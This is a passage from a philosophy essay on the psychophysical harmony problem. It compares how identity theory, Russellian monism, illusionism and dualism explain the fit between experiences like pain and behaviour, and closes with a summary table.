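This conclusion depends on taking the possibility of visitors seriously. Someone who is certain that there is no God can still draw a weaker conclusion. A stone circle on an uninhabited island would be surprising whether or not people can move boulders, so it gives us no reason to believe that people can't move them. Likewise, harmony gives us no reason to prefer functionalism to dualism. This still removes physicalism's apparent advantage on luck, at least for physicalists who think pain is bad by nature.

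Physicalists can resist in two ways. They can say that "pain" just means a state that makes people withdraw, so we could have known in advance what sort of state pain would be. Cutter and Crummett set this view aside because they assume, like most physicalists today, that we can't work out by reasoning alone which experiences go with which physical states. Alternatively, physicalists can agree with Pautz's identity theorist that pain gives reasons because of its causal role, so the reasons will fit whichever state pain is. To rule this out, Cutter and Crummett need their earlier argument that a bodiless mind's agony would be bad too.

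The second way also helps explain why some reports about experience are accurate. If experiences are neural states, similar experiences are presumably similar neural states, which will often have similar effects on what people say. So an identity theorist can expect people to be roughly right about which colour experiences are alike, as long as the similarities we feel are the ones that affect speech.

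Some physicalists would object that identities don't need explaining. We can explain why Samuel Clemens called himself Mark Twain, but not why Clemens is the same person as Twain. Cutter and Crummett find this objection somewhat plausible and don't rely on rejecting it. They report that Chalmers rejects it and thinks "harmonious identities" are "potentially in need of explanation".

A pattern of identities can need explaining even if no single identity does. Suppose the eight members of a chess club's committee turn out to be the eight spies the police have been looking for. We would want to know why every spy is on the committee, and the explanation would describe how the same people came to be both spies and committee members. A functionalist who thinks pain is bad by nature can't give this kind of explanation, because on her view pain has always been both bad and F. She can say that the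 pattern has no explanation, but she can't say that her theory led us to expect it.

### Whether Russellian monists can avoid it the same way

Reductive Russellian monists also identify experiences with physical properties, but this doesn't let them avoid the luck the way identity theorists do. On their view, Russell's experience of the tomato is B+, but what he says and does depends on B, the neural state described without its quiddities. People in a mismatch world are in B but not in B+, so the experience and the state that governs behavior could still fail to match.

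The monist can still say that experiences give reasons because of their causal role. Like the view that we learn to dislike pain, this removes the luck from pleasure and pain, because whichever experiences people pursued would be the pleasant ones, however much the quiddities varied.

It also makes zombies harder to deal with. Structural zombies have states with the same causal roles as our pains. If a causal role is enough to make a state bad, these states are as bad as pain, though nobody feels them. An identity theorist can accept a similar conclusion about silicon creatures, but a Russellian monist thinks the difference between us and zombies is enormous. She could say that only experiences can be good or bad, and that their causal roles settle which they are. We would then be lucky to have experiences, but not lucky that the good and bad ones occur in the right places. This view is consistent,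 but it implies that quiddities affect how an experience feels without affecting how good it is to have.

The proposal works less well for sight. In Pautz's dark world, a goalkeeper has the same visual experience of blackness whether the ball goes left or right. If causal role alone settles what an experience justifies, this same experience justifies him in believing first that the ball is on the left and then that it is on the right. An identity theorist can avoid this result, because she can identify the different brain states behind these beliefs with different experiences. The Russellian monist can't do so in a world where the quiddities make all those states feel the same. The goalkeeper would also be wrong when he said that the ball looked different from the grass.

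Pautz mentions that identity theorists could also build people's typical responses into the experience itself. A Russellian monist could likewise say that pain is a state that has the right quiddities and makes people withdraw. Nobody could then be in pain and pursue it. But we seem able to conceive of people who pursue pain, and Russellian monists rely on conceivability when they argue against physicalists. The luck would also return in another form. With other quiddities, the state that makes people withdraw might feel delightful. It wouldn't count as pain, but we could still ask why our own withdrawals don't come with a feeling like that.

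### Illusionism and interactionism

Illusionists remove the problem by denying that there are any experiences to match. They hold that we only seem to be conscious. Pautz first responds that he is sometimes certain he is having an experience, but then worries that he can't explain where this certainty comes from. Direct acquaintance with our experiences might explain it, but he thinks someone could be directly acquainted with the redness of a tomato and still reasonably become less confident of it after hearing misleading arguments that colours are illusions.

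Even if we can't be certain, Pautz thinks illusionism doesn't help. Illusionists have to explain how we can represent ourselves as conscious of redness if nobody has ever been conscious of it and we can't define what it would be. He suspects that only an irreducible kind of representation could do this, which would bring back the laws that physicalists hoped to avoid. And if the illusion of pain by its nature gives us a reason to avoid it, we can still ask why the illusion is paired with withdrawal.

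Illusionists can avoid the second objection by denying that illusions give reasons by nature, just as identity theorists deny that experiences do. The first objection is more serious, but it depends on Pautz's view that consciousness is indefinable, which illusionists needn't accept. In any case, Russellian monists can't use illusionism, because they posit special quiddities to account for experiences that they think are real.

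Interactionist dualists accept experiences but reject causal closure. They can say that people withdraw because they are in pain. Cutter and Crummett answer that causation alone doesn't produce a fit, and they return to the machine that makes a high-pitched noise before it prints HIGH. Even if the sounds influence the printing, most kinds of influence would not make the words describe the sounds. Higher sounds might have made the machine choose letters near the end of the alphabet, for example, and louder ones might have made it print longer words.

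Similarly, pleasure might have caused withdrawal, so interactionists need a more specific law, such as Saad's law about appropriate responses. Pautz thinks this gives them an advantage over theories on which closure holds, but Cutter and Crummett's version of the law is consistent with closure and would explain the match equally well. So interactionism gives dualists another way to explain the match, though with a serious drawback, but rejecting closure doesn't itself explain it.

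### Whether Russellian monism is a stable third option

The synthesis argument also assumes that Russellian monism is a real alternative to physicalism and dualism. Kind, in *Pessimism about Russellian Monism*, doubts that it gets us past the dispute between them. She considers four versions, on which the quiddities are phenomenal, protophenomenal, neutral or physical, and argues that there are really only two, one with phenomenal quiddities and one with non-phenomenal quiddities. Protophenomenal properties are by definition not phenomenal, so they must be neutral or physical. A neutral property that underlies mass or charge belongs to the nature of physical objects, so we may as well call it physical.

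Kind imagines a dualist who can't explain how experiences have effects, and a physicalist who can't answer the zombie argument. Both become Russellian monists and are relieved. But the former dualist says the quiddities are phenomenal and the former physicalist says they aren't, so they still disagree about whether consciousness is fundamental. Kind allows that one of them may be right, and that both may have improved on their old theories. Her argument shows that Russellian monists haven't settled the main disagreement between dualists and physicalists, but it leaves open whether Russellian monism has the virtues Chalmers claims for it.

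Cutter, in *Against the Middle Ground*, goes further and argues that anyone who accepts the zombie argument should become a dualist. Nobody knows in detail how brains are related to experiences, so the argument has to rely on the general principle that no truths about structure are enough to deduce a truth about experience. Cutter thinks other principles are about as plausible. One is that we could never deduce that a whole is conscious from the intrinsic properties and arrangement of its parts. Another is that we could never deduce that someone has a sensation of yellow from truths that don't mention that sensation. Electrons presumably don't have sensations of yellow, so the second principle would rule out both the panpsychist and panprotopsychist versions of Russellian monism.

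A Russellian monist can reply that we don't know what the quiddities are, so we can't tell what someone could deduce from them. Cutter answers that a physicalist could appeal to our ignorance of the physical facts in the same way. But the two cases aren't quite alike, because we can list the vocabulary for stating any structural truth and so know what kind of truth it would be, whereas "intrinsic property" covers properties that nobody has ever conceived of. The principle about yellow is harder to resist, because it seems to depend on our idea of the sensation and not on how much we know about its causes.

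Cutter also appeals to ghosts, hypothetical beings that have all our experiences but no bodies or parts. If ghosts are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then a sensation can't be identical with having parts in a certain arrangement. This is a strong argument against reductive Russellian monists who accept the zombie argument. Pautz makes a similar argument. A primitivist can allow ghosts by saying that experiences have a basis in quiddities in our world but not in every world.

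Cutter replies that this raises a problem about introspection. Many Russellian monists think that having an experience reveals its whole nature. Cutter thinks that if experiences depended on something more basic, introspection should reveal this, just as someone who fully understood what a table is would know that nothing could be a table without having other properties that make it one. Pautz disagrees, because he thinks a primitivist can distinguish what an experience is from what gives rise to it. Cutter himself considers the introspection argument less decisive than the one against the reductive version.

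If Cutter is right, people who trust the zombie argument should be dualists and everyone else should be physicalists. Neither view by itself removes the problem of luck.

### What each theory leaves unexplained

The table assumes that nobody adds a designer, a law about reasons or the phenomenal powers view.

| Theory | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|
| Identity theory, with reasons that depend on causal role | Why agony seems bad whatever it causes |
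| Identity theory, with pain bad by nature | Why pain is identical with a state that makes people withdraw |
| Emergent physicalism | Why the necessary laws pair brain states with fitting experiences |
| Illusionism | How we can seem to have experiences if nobody has ever had one |
| Dualism with causal closure | Why the psychophysical laws are harmonious |
| Interactionist dualism | Why experiences cause the responses they give reasons for |
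| Reductive Russellian monism | Why our quiddities yield fitting experiences, and how our words pick out B+ and not B |
| Primitivist Russellian monism | Why our quiddities and the grounding laws together yield fitting experiences |
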